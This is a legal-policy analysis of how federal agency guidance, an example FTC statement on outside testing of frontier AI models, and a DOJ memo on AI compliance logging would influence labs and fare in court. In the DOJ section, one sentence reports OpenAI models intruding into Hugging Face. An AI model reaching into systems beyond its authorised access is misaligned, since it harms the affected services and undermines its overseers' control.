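Federal inspectors visit each mine four times a year. Mine operators get to know their inspectors and routinely receive guidance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other workplaces, has so few inspectors that an average employer can expect a visit about once a century. John Newquist, who worked at OSHA for 29 years, told Parrillo that the average construction company or manufacturer follows OSHA guidance "not at all".

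Frequent inspection gives a company a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. When the rules are complicated, every company eventually breaks one, and it wants the inspector to treat the violation as an honest mistake. Following guidance is an easy way to earn the inspector's trust. Banks, which examiners visit regularly, are the clearest example.

No agency examines frontier labs in this way under a general statute. Anthropic's promise to give the government early access to its models may create such a relationship, but only with the officials who receive that access. The FTC deals with companies mostly when it investigates them.

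Compliance staff can also lead a company to follow guidance. In 1991 new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged companies to set up compliance programmes, and some large firms have since hired hundreds or thousands of compliance officers. Many of them are not lawyers. A former Federal Reserve official said that they want to know what they have to do, and don't care whether the answer comes from a rule or from guidance. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company could not remember any colleague asking whether the firm could ignore a guidance document.

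Expertise can make companies less willing to follow guidance that does not bind them. Some large employers know more about workplace safety than OSHA does, and their specialists get frustrated with its guidance. Frontier labs are probably similar, because their researchers know far more about testing models than the FTC's staff do. But a researcher who already wants outside testing could use an FTC statement to persuade colleagues who want to launch sooner.

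### Fear of enforcement

A company considering ignoring guidance weighs the gain against the chance that the agency notices and sues, the cost of the case, the chance of losing and the likely penalty. Interviewees described something close to this calculation, and an executive at a drug manufacturer said the company explicitly multiplies probability by damage.

In a hypothetical case, an AI lab could launch a month earlier and earn an extra $50 million by skipping outside testing. The lab sees a 10% chance that the FTC will sue, and expects a lawsuit to cost $20 million in legal fees and distraction. With no fine likely for a first breach, the expected cost of ignoring the example statement is $2 million. At those odds, a lawsuit would have to cost the lab $500 million to cancel out the gain. An injunction that kept its main model off the market might cost that much, but an order to test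 the next model would not.

Bad publicity could add to the cost. Parrillo reviewed statistical studies of how share prices change after news of an investigation or misconduct. When a company harms its own customers or investors, its shares tend to lose more value than it later pays in penalties and damages, and in accounting-fraud cases they lose about seven times as much as the penalties. When the victims are outsiders, as with pollution, the loss roughly matches the expected payments. The example statement mainly protects outsiders, such as hospitals that criminals might hack. A lab's reputation would therefore probably suffer less than if it had cheated its users, unless customers took the case as a sign that the lab is careless about their security too.

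Parrillo found the FTC's guidance relatively weak compared with that of some other agencies. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, described a campaign against companies that cheated people trying to settle their debts. The FTC brought about 25 cases and had to prove each violation individually, while many other scams continued. The scammers gave up only after the agency issued a legislative rule that made cases quick to win.

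Guidance did little to change how respectable companies behaved. The FTC tends to win only against businesses that fall below a standard their industry already accepts, so Vladeck thought guidance could not create a new, "aspirational" one. The exception was the FTC's 2009 guidance on product endorsements, which changed how reputable firms behaved on social media, but it restored an old norm that the new medium had disrupted.

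This part of the study relies heavily on Vladeck and one former official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said companies generally cared what the Bureau thought but cared little about the FTC. Two people are not much evidence, but their account is what one would expect from the rest of the study, because the FTC has no approval power over consumer products and little routine contact with the companies it regulates.

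### Safe harbours and private lawsuits

An agency can also reward good behaviour. Since 1995 the EPA has promised lower penalties to companies that audit themselves and report the violations they find. The promise is officially nonbinding, but companies use it. In a statistical study that Parrillo cites, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that reported their own Clean Air Act violations also had fewer inspections later, even after controlling for other factors.

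The example statement offers no such safe harbour. In it, the FTC calls an untested release unfair but does not promise to leave a tested one alone. The FTC could add that promise, but companies would gain little from it because a first FTC case is not very dangerous to them. The agency also could not promise that a state attorney general or an injured hospital won't sue.

Private lawsuits may be the bigger worry. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may let the parties use official guidance as evidence of what careful companies do. A hospital suing a developer over an attack could cite the example statement to argue that a careful developer would have had the model tested. A developer that had commissioned outside tests could use the same statement in its defence. Neither argument would settle the case, since a court can find a company careful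 or careless whether or not it followed the guidance.

The damages in such a case could far exceed an FTC penalty, so frontier developers do face this pressure, but its strength is hard to estimate. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the model made a difference to the attack and that outside testing would have prevented it. Interviewees told Parrillo that in other industries, FDA warning letters can prompt class actions and suits by state attorneys general, but there is little published data on how much companies fear such suits.

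### Threats as a way to regulate new industries

If guidance can change conduct without public comment, agencies have an incentive to use it instead of making rules. In *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group critical of the practice, counted more than 73,000 federal guidance materials in autumn 2020 and almost 110,000 by summer 2022. These totals include a lot of trivial material. In *Strategic or Sincere?*, Raso (2010) looked only at significant guidance and found little evidence that agencies used it on a wide scale to avoid the rulemaking process.

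Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that informal pressure is sometimes the better choice. Wu's "threats" include speeches, warning letters and guidance that tell an industry what will get it into trouble. When an industry is changing quickly, a binding rule may lock in a bad guess, while doing nothing may let harmful practices become established. A warning is easier to take back than a rule. Wu expected agencies to move to formal procedures once they understood the industry better.

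Jerry Brito replied in 2014 that threats let an agency impose its wishes without public comment or a realistic chance of court review. Nathan Cortez objected in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that a tentative policy can remain in place for decades, long after the technology has stopped being new. Cortez cited the FDA's handling of medical software and suggested that agencies could instead make binding rules with expiry dates.

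Frontier AI closely fits Wu's description of an uncertain, fast-changing industry. But an agency must be able to back up its threats, and Vladeck's experience suggests that the FTC often can't. Commerce can, as its June letter to Anthropic showed, so Brito's objection is more serious when the threat comes from Commerce.

### The Justice Department's December memo

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memo on AI and corporate compliance. It applies to companies that "develop, deploy, or use" the technology, so it covers frontier labs as well as their customers (Department of Justice, 2026). The memo uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because a September executive order directs agencies to use that name.

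The Department of Justice's memo on corporate use of AI creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology, testing method or record-keeping method. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department also disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI. In administrative law terms, the memo is close to a policy statement.

How prosecutors use their discretion matters a great deal to a company under investigation. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company consider the quality of its compliance programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the decision. The department added questions about AI risk to that document in September 2024, and Blanche's memo supplements it.

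Prosecutors may give a company credit for a compliance programme that devoted "appropriate attention and resources" to AI, even if it failed to prevent the crime. Detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in the company's favour. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough. Prosecutors should look at what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it and whether the controls matched the risks.

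The most concrete part of the DOJ memo is about records. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that prosecutors should check whether a company's records give a reliable account of the instructions people gave, the warnings they received and the system's actions. Prosecutors should specifically ask whether zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers, was a reasonable choice given the risks.

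A manufacturer might use an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers overnight. No law in the memo requires the manufacturer to keep logs of what the agent does. But if investigators ask about a bribe two years later, the company can't go back and create the logs, and without them it will struggle to show that its controls worked. A compliance officer who reads the memo therefore has a good reason to start paying for log storage now. Customers may also ask AI developers for better logging tools, which would change the developers' products without a government order.

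The reward for cooperation can be large. Benesch, a law firm, notes that under the department's corporate enforcement policy, a company that reports its own misconduct can avoid prosecution altogether. Even one that doesn't meet all the requirements will usually get a three-year non-prosecution agreement. Few companies would risk a criminal charge to save on record-keeping, so the memo is more likely to change conduct than an FTC statement.

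This guidance is much less useful for overseeing frontier development, because the department needs a crime to prosecute. Releasing an untested model is not generally a crime, and under the memo a system's unexpected behaviour does not create criminal liability on its own. If nobody responsible at OpenAI intended or deliberately ignored its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, the intrusion alone would not make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors might still ask for the logs while investigating whether anyone had.

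How aggressively the department will enforce the law is also uncertain. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, reported that Blanche, then deputy attorney general, prioritized prosecuting individuals and accepted that not all corporate misconduct calls for charging the company. But Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that in October 2026 the department told prosecutors in corporate fraud cases to give great weight to factors that include threats to national security. A case involving a model with advanced hacking ability might well qualify.

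### Would labs follow the example statement?

Most large American labs would probably say that they follow the statement. It requires only that "parties independent of the developer" test the model, and doesn't specify how much time or access they must have or what they should look for. A lab could hire a friendly contractor for two days and announce that it had complied. Because complying can take so little effort, even a small risk of a lawsuit or an embarrassing headline is reason enough to do it.

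Demanding guidance would be harder to enforce. If the FTC said it expected a month of testing with full access to the model, labs that already test this way would continue, and might welcome guidance that made their competitors look bad. A lab that was behind would gain the most from skipping the testing, and the FTC would have to prove that skipping it was unfair. According to Vladeck, the agency would have a reasonable chance of proving this only if thorough outside testing was already normal in the industry.

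The statement could therefore help make a common practice nearly universal, but it probably couldn't establish a costly new one. It would have the least influence over a developer that publishes its weights and has few assets or customers in the United States. Such a developer has little to fear from an American lawsuit, especially once the weights are public.

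## How guidance can be challenged in court

A developer that objects to the example statement could ignore it, wait for the FTC to sue, and then argue that Section 5 doesn't require outside testing. It could also sue the FTC first and ask a judge to cancel the statement. Suing first is safer because the developer gets an answer before it risks breaking the law. But judges often refuse to hear such cases until the agency has enforced its view against somebody.

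The usual basis for suing first is the APA. The developer has to show that the guidance injures it, that the guidance is a final agency action, and that the dispute is ripe, meaning ready for a court to decide. (Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the APA, so Commerce's letter to Anthropic raises different problems.)

### Who may sue

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the guidance causes and a court order could relieve. Someone the guidance is aimed at can usually show this easily. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, published guidance condemning blanket bans on hiring people with criminal records. Texas, which bars people with felony convictions from many public jobs, sued. In *Texas v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal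 appeals court that covers Texas, found that the state had standing because the guidance increased its regulatory burden and pressured it to change its laws. The court also counted the state's lost chance to comment on the guidance as an injury.

Standing is harder to show when the effect is hypothetical. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, dismissed part of a challenge to EPA provisions on fine-particle pollution because the challengers could not point to one instance in which the change was likely to hurt them.

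### Final agency action

Most disputes over guidance are about finality. Under the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Bennett v. Spear*, an agency's action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and the action determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Courts have struggled to apply this test to guidance. The D.C. Circuit (2020) called the question "seemingly labyrinthine" when it refused to review an EPA guidance document.

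Companies like to cite the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). Power plants need operating permits from their states, and the EPA can block a permit it objects to. A 1992 EPA rule required "periodic monitoring" of emissions where the existing standard required none. In 1998 two senior EPA officials issued 19 pages of guidance directing states to check whether existing monitoring was good enough and to add more if it wasn't. The last paragraph stated that the document was only guidance and not final agency action.

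The court dismissed that paragraph as boilerplate that the EPA had been adding to its guidance since 1991. Everything before it, the court wrote, "reads like a ukase", the decree of a tsar. The EPA admitted that its position was settled, that its field staff had to follow it, and that almost every state had complied. State officials were already demanding continuous electronic smoke monitors from companies whose standards required only that a trained observer look at the plume. The court held that the guidance was final and struck down the parts the companies had challenged.

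Fourteen years later, in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the D.C. Circuit refused to review an EPA document even though the agency had titled it "Final Guidance". Surface coal mining makes streams saltier, which raises the water's electrical conductivity and can harm aquatic life. The guidance recommended that conductivity in Appalachian streams not exceed 300 to 500 microsiemens per centimetre. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the guidance was legally "meaningless". The EPA's lawyer had told the judges that states were free to ignore it. It had disclaimers throughout and contained no relevant commands, and the thin record didn't suggest that the EPA was treating it as binding.

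The mining companies answered that they had no real choice, because the EPA could object to their permits. The court accepted that they might feel pressure but held that pressure is not a legal consequence. A company could sue once it had lost a permit, and the EPA would then have to defend its policy "just as if the policy statement had never been issued".

The EPA had similar practical power over the companies in both cases because it could block permits, but it gave the states orders in 1998 and recommendations in 2011. Part of that difference is just drafting, since an agency lawyer who has read both opinions knows to write "recommend" instead of "must" and to repeat the disclaimer every few pages.

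Who in the agency issues the guidance also matters. Telemarketers use "soundboard" software to play recorded clips to the people they call while a live agent listens. In 2009 FTC staff told one company that the agency's ban on most recorded sales calls did not cover soundboard calls. Complaints followed, and staff learned that agents were often running several calls at once. In 2016 the staff reversed their view and gave the industry six months to adjust, and a trade association sued.

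The Soundboard Association lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) because the opinion it challenged came only from staff and so wasn't final agency action. Under FTC regulations, staff advice doesn't bind the commissioners, and the association could have asked them for their own view. The majority also worried that if companies could sue over informal advice, staff would give less of it. Judge Patricia Millett dissented, objecting that the majority had looked at finality only from the Commission's side. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Mauro and Coyle (2019) reported in *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*.

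The Fifth Circuit treated the EEOC's guidance as final, and therefore reviewable, because it bound the agency. EEOC staff had to treat blanket bans as unlawful and couldn't accept a racially balanced workforce as a defence. The guidance also described two hiring procedures that would "consistently" satisfy the law, which the court treated as safe harbours. The court reached this result even though the statute the guidance interpreted, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, lets the EEOC make only procedural rules and makes the Attorney General the only federal official who can sue a state employer under it.

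In *National Mining*, the D.C. Circuit gave the most weight to whether the guidance imposed a new legal duty on regulated parties. In *Texas v. EEOC*, the Fifth Circuit gave the most weight to whether the agency had committed itself to a position. The decisions don't directly contradict each other, because the EEOC conceded that its guidance bound the agency and the EPA made no such concession. But many guidance documents commit the agency without imposing any new duty on companies, so the choice of court can decide the case.

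### Rules disguised as guidance

Once a court agrees to review guidance, challengers' main procedural argument is that the document is really a legislative rule, which the agency should have put through notice and comment. *Perez* ended the requirement to take comments before changing a settled interpretation, but companies can still argue that a supposed interpretation is a new legislative rule.

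In the ladder example, the document about step stools only interprets the statute. A document stating that ladders must hold 400 pounds instead of 300 would change the agency's legislative rule, whatever the agency called it.

In practice, the line between guidance and a binding rule can be unclear, so judges weigh several factors. The D.C. Circuit gives the most weight to a document's actual legal effect, followed by how the agency describes the document and whether the agency later treats it as binding. Mandatory wording can be enough by itself. In General Electric v. EPA (2002), the D.C. Circuit held that an EPA document was a legislative rule because its wording purported to bind both applicants and the agency. The court didn't need to consider how the EPA had applied it.

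The D.C. Circuit decided *Appalachian Power* by comparing the guidance with the earlier rule. The 1992 rule filled gaps where a standard had no regular testing, but under the guidance, states were to second-guess standards that already had it. The companies said a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 a test, moving a plant from yearly to monthly testing would raise its annual bill from $30,000 to $360,000. The court thought nobody could seriously deny that such a change was substantive.

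An agency that loses this argument can try again with notice and comment if it has the power to make the rule, but the EEOC lacked that power. The trial judge had blocked the agency from enforcing its guidance against Texas until it took comments. Manatt's *EEOC Can’t Mess With Texas, Fifth Circuit Says* reports that the appeals court removed that condition because taking comments could not have made the rule lawful. The court also barred the EEOC and the Attorney General from treating the guidance as binding in any respect.

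### Whether the dispute is ripe

Agencies often argue that a court should wait for an enforcement case with concrete facts. This argument is stronger when the outcome depends on those facts. In *Appalachian Power*, the EPA wanted the judges to wait for a dispute over a particular permit, but the companies were challenging a general instruction to the states, and no single permit would have made its legality clearer. Whether a document is a legislative rule is also mostly a legal question, which a judge can answer by reading the document.

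Agencies tend to contest standing, finality and ripeness together. EPA did so when an environmental group challenged its guidance on ozone, and the D.C. Circuit (2011) rejected all three arguments.

### A bank examiner's manual

Companies can also challenge instructions that an agency writes for its own staff. In March 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) updated its examiners' manual so they would look for discrimination as an "unfair" practice across consumer finance. Federal lending law already banned discrimination in credit, but the update went well beyond that. Examiners would review matters such as companies' algorithms and customer demographics, according to an Eastern District of Texas opinion (2023).

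The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Bankers Association and several Texas groups sued the CFPB over its UDAAP examination manual. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the CFPB argued that the manual set procedures for examiners without committing the agency to a legal position on any particular practice. Judge Campbell Barker disagreed. The ABA Banking Journal's *Texas federal court rules for ABA, trades in CFPB UDAAP manual litigation* (2023), published by one of the plaintiffs, reports that he found the manual took a new legal position and that the plaintiffs had standing because their members would spend money to comply.

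The ruling makes sense because banks prepare in advance what they know their examiners will ask for, even though the manual is addressed to the examiners.

Barker ruled for the plaintiffs on two grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. One was that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional, a theory the Supreme Court rejected in 2024. The other was that Congress had not clearly given the agency this power over discrimination, a question of statutory interpretation. Lawyers at Kelley Drye wrote in *Texas Court Puts Hold on CFPB’s Use of Unfairness Authority* that the decision could also affect the FTC's attempts to use its unfairness authority in new ways.

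The CFPB appealed in November 2023, but no appeals court ruled on the manual. After the change of administration, the agency agreed with the plaintiffs to drop the update, Bloomberg Law reported in *CFPB Drops Appeal Over Biden-Era Policy on ‘Unfair’ Practices* (2025). The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 May 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Agrees to Dismiss CFPB’s UDAAP Examination Manual Appeal* (2025). Barker's opinion is therefore a useful precedent for challengers but does not bind other judges.

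### What a court can order

A judge who finds guidance unlawful can vacate it, which cancels the document, or issue an injunction, which forbids officials to act on it. Judge Barker did both in the Eastern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2023). The vacatur cancelled the manual update for everyone, but the injunction protected only members of the plaintiff groups. Officials violated the injunction only if they knowingly pursued a member, so a bank under examination had good reason to mention its membership.

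The difference between the two orders became more important in June 2025, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA*, a dispute over birthright citizenship, restricted injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counts 34 cases in which federal courts had issued such injunctions during roughly the first five months of President Trump's second term. But a footnote in the decision, quoted on the Yale law blog Notice & Comment, left open whether the APA lets courts vacate agency action.

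Several lower courts have decided that they can still cancel unlawful agency action for everyone after *CASA*. Crowell & Moring's *APA Relief May Blunt Justices’ Universal Injunction Ruling* reports that within a week of the decision, Judge Randolph Moss in Washington wrote that unlawful guidance must be "set aside", meaning cancelled. A court hearing a case from the American Hospital Association agreed that *CASA* doesn't limit this remedy, called vacatur, to the plaintiffs, according to JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*. Judges can also suspend an agency action for everyone while a case is pending, according to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026).

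The opposing argument is that *CASA*'s logic applies to vacatur too. One contributor to Notice & Comment would allow vacatur only where the plaintiff can't get complete relief without it. In *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, the Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that more plaintiffs would ask for vacatur just as its legal basis became less secure.

Universal vacatur may matter less for guidance than for a legislative rule, because guidance creates no legal duty that cancelling it would end. If a court cancelled the example statement, the FTC could still bring the same case against a developer unless the court also rejected the agency's reading of Section 5.

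### Lawsuits against old guidance

Most APA claims have a six-year time limit, which courts commonly counted from the date of the agency's action until the Supreme Court decided *Corner Post* in 2024. A truck stop that opened in 2018 had sued in 2021 over a 2011 Federal Reserve regulation on the fees that banks charge shops for debit-card payments. Lower courts ruled that it was too late, but the Supreme Court allowed the suit, holding that the six years start when the agency's action injures the particular plaintiff. Justice Jackson warned in dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits", although Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court’s Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) notes that late challengers can still lose on the merits.

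The case involved a regulation, but the time limit applies to APA claims against any final agency action, including guidance that counts as one. If the FTC issued the example statement in 2027, a developer founded in 2034 could challenge it. New AI companies are founded often, so guidance for the industry would never be entirely safe from suit.

### Soft and firm guidance

Under these rules, an agency invites a lawsuit if it writes guidance so firmly that companies feel they must obey it. It can escape court review by softening the language enough, but companies can then ignore the guidance without legal penalty.

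The 1998 EPA guidance fits this pattern well. It was firm, nearly every state followed it, and a court struck down its central instructions after 19 months. The CFPB's manual lasted about 18 months. Courts also ruled against the EEOC's guidance, first in the trial court and then on appeal in 2019, seven years after the agency published it. In *Texas Wins Fight Over Obama-Era Criminal Record Check Policy* (2019), employment lawyers told Bloomberg Law that many employers had moved away from blanket bans by the time of the appeal ruling. It is unclear how much of that change the guidance caused, since many states and cities were passing their own hiring laws at the time. Still, firm guidance can have years to change habits before a court stops it.

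The mining and soundboard cases fit this trade-off less well. Coal companies believed they had to meet the EPA's recommended conductivity levels to get permits, but the court still found nothing to review. In the soundboard case, a trade group had told FTC staff that no call centre would use the software if each agent could handle only one call at a time. The staff letter therefore threatened a large part of the industry's business even though it wasn't binding, and the industry couldn't get a court to decide whether the letter was right. The trade-off is weaker than it looks because companies respond to everything an agency can do to them, not just to the legal effects that judges consider.

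Guidance can also go unchallenged for years because it benefits the companies it covers. The soundboard industry relied on the 2009 letter for seven years and sued when the FTC's staff withdrew it. In the meantime, some companies cited the letter as a defence when consumers sued them, even though they were using the software in ways it had never approved.

An agency that controls something companies need, as the EPA does with permits and pesticide registrations, can get them to follow its guidance without much risk of a lawsuit. Companies have a reason not to sue the office that will decide their next application. The FTC has no such control over frontier AI developers, so it faces nearly the full trade-off between getting compliance and avoiding lawsuits.

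### Suing over the example statement

A developer that releases models with advanced hacking ability and doesn't use outside testers would probably have standing to sue, because the statement describes its conduct as illegal. A trade association could sue if it had one such member. The large labs might not join a challenge, since a brief test by a friendly contractor would satisfy the statement.

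The FTC would have difficulty arguing that the example statement isn't a completed decision, because it comes from the Commission rather than its staff. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Soundboard* that a Commission opinion "might" count as a completed decision.

Legal consequences are harder to show. The statement doesn't order anyone to test a model, and the FTC would have to prove every element of unfairness with or without it. In *Soundboard*, the agency conceded that a staff letter could help show that a company knowingly broke the rule, but a first breach of Section 5 usually carries no fine, so such evidence would matter less here. Under *National Mining*, a court in Washington would probably dismiss the case.

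The developer's best precedent for getting guidance reviewed is *Frozen Food Express*, a 1956 Supreme Court decision that the Fifth Circuit relied on in the EEOC case. The Interstate Commerce Commission had published an order listing the goods it thought truckers could carry exempt from regulation. The order only gave notice of how the Commission read the statute, yet the Court allowed review. But the order followed a formal investigation and hearing, and truckers who misjudged which goods were exempt risked civil and criminal penalties.

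The developer would have a better chance in Texas. In the statement's second sentence, the Commission says it "will apply this view when deciding which cases to bring", which sounds like a commitment. The FTC would reply that it keeps full discretion over whom to sue, and that the dispute isn't ripe because unfairness depends on the particular model and the harm it is likely to cause. Both arguments are respectable, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning favours the developer on finality. A national trade association could probably file in Texas by joining with a local group, as the US Chamber did with the Longview Chamber of Commerce in the CFPB case.

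Small changes in wording would affect the guidance's chances in court. If the FTC wrote that it "may consider" the absence of outside testing, the guidance would be much safer in either court, but developers would learn almost nothing about the agency's plans. If the FTC promised not to sue developers that complete a specified month of testing, more of them might comply. But the promise would be a safe harbour like the EEOC's, and the specified month would look like a new rule. If a court agreed that it was one, the FTC would have to start again using its slow special rulemaking procedure.

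## How courts read old statutes after Loper Bright

If a developer challenges the example statement, a judge may have to decide what Section 5 of the FTC Act means. For forty years, judges often had to accept an agency's interpretation of a statute if it was reasonable. Since June 2024, they have had to interpret the statute themselves.

### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source. The Supreme Court upheld that reading using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

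*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) gives an example. Congress had authorised the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor above 1 horsepower isn't small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. After *Loper Bright*, the judges would have to decide for themselves whether a 2-horsepower motor is small.

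The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the Chevron rule. Herring fishers had challenged a regulation that made them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats, and two appeals courts had deferred to the agency's reading of the statute. Six Justices held that such deference violates the APA, which tells the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". They reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has one best meaning, and "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". They left the lower courts to decide who should pay for the observers.

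The Court also said that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. In the 2018 decision it quoted on this point, however, the Court had added that new applications may arise as the world changes. The 1938 ban on unfair practices can therefore cover conduct, including uses of AI, that was impossible when Congress wrote it.

A fixed meaning makes it harder for agencies to change how they interpret a statute. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* (Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen, 2026) describes a race to the courthouse, in which each side tries to lock in its preferred reading. If an appeals court rejected the FTC's reading of Section 5, a later Commission couldn't revive it in that court's territory just because its members had changed after an election. If the court accepted the reading, a later, more sceptical Commission would find it equally hard to undo.

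### What an agency keeps

An agency can still try to persuade the court. *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) involved a federal official's published guidance on when on-call time counts as working time. The Supreme Court said judges should weigh an agency's view by how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, along with anything else that gives it "power to persuade". The Court kept this approach in *Loper Bright* and added that an agency's reading may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

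Lower courts disagree about how much weight to give agency interpretations under Skidmore. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* reports that some observers thought the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had applied Skidmore so generously that it revived Chevron. The Fifth Circuit has questioned whether Skidmore has any value.

Courts also still defer to agencies on facts. Under the APA, a court upholds an agency's findings from a formal hearing if substantial evidence supports them, and the FTC Act has a similar provision. This gives the FTC a reason to bring a novel AI case before its own administrative judge. If the Commission found after a hearing that a model was likely to help criminals break into hospitals, an appeals court would generally have to accept that finding. If the FTC sued for an injunction instead, the trial judge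 would decide the facts.

After *Loper Bright*, an agency's most valuable remaining power is the discretion Congress gave it. Some statutes authorise an agency to define a term, as the pesticide statute does with "pest". Others use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In both cases, the court checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly, but doesn't replace the agency's choice with its own. A lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* says that a general power to make rules isn't enough and that the power must include some degree of discretion.

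Bullock suggests that Congress could give the Commerce Department discretion to define "frontier model". A company that challenged the definition would then have to show that the department had exceeded its discretion, which is much harder than showing that another definition is better.

### Why guidance lost less than rules

Agency guidance often didn't get Chevron deference even before *Loper Bright*. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), a Texas county made sheriff's deputies use up their accumulated time off to avoid paying them for it. The Labor Department had written in an opinion letter that employers needed the workers' agreement to do this. The Supreme Court said that opinion letters, policy statements, agency manuals and enforcement guidelines deserve only Skidmore weight, and it found the letter unpersuasive.

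*United States v. Mead* (2001) reached a similar result for letters in which customs officials decide which tariff applies to a product. The letter at issue classified day planners as bound diaries. Customs offices issued more than 10,000 such letters a year, and the Court did not believe Congress meant each of them to have the force of law. After *Mead*, *Chevron* mostly applied to rules that had gone through notice and comment and to decisions from formal hearings.

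*Loper Bright* therefore reduced deference to legislative rules more than deference to guidance. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, 2017) covers 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and 56% when it applied *Skidmore*. If courts were already upholding guidance at something like the lower rate, guidance had less to lose when *Chevron* ended.

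But guidance has also lost some of its influence indirectly. An agency used to be able to publish an interpretation as guidance, see how companies reacted, and later turn it into a legislative rule that courts would defer to, so companies had a reason to take the guidance seriously. Now a court might reject the rule for the same reason it would reject the guidance, unless Congress gave the agency discretion over the subject.

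### The major questions doctrine

Courts view some claims of agency power with more suspicion than ordinary interpretations. They are most likely to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, when an agency finds a large new power in an old statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Critics would accuse the FTC of doing roughly that.

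The old statute in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) let the EPA set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually based them on ways a plant could run more cleanly, but in 2015 it based them partly on shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Six Justices held that Congress had not clearly authorised this. They noted that the EPA had never used the provision this way and that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme.

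The Supreme Court tested the doctrine on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports, relying on the act's power to "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026, six Justices held that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. They reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Justice Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the act's main provision and observed that none of the other 98 raises revenue.

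Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no president had used the act to impose tariffs in its half century and that the economic stakes ran into trillions of dollars. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the act did not authorize the tariffs but thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. All six agreed on the ordinary reading, so the Court would have ruled against the tariffs even without the doctrine.

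Commentators disagree about what the tariff ruling means for later cases. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky concludes that at least five Justices, and probably six, would apply the major questions doctrine only if the claimed power is unheralded, transforms the agency's role and has vast significance. Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, thinks the doctrine may matter less than it used to, partly because Justice Barrett now describes it as ordinary interpretation. Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), sees more for challengers to use. The firm notes that the three-Justice opinion rejected an exception for emergency statutes, and it expects companies to cite that opinion against sanctions and export restrictions.

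The votes suggest that the doctrine threatens the FTC more than it threatens the Commerce Department's export controls. Six Justices accept some version of it in domestic cases, such as one against an AI developer. But three of them, the dissenters Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, would keep it out of foreign affairs. The other three Justices avoid the doctrine altogether, so six might not apply it to an export restriction.

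### McLaughlin and the FCC's ruling on AI voices

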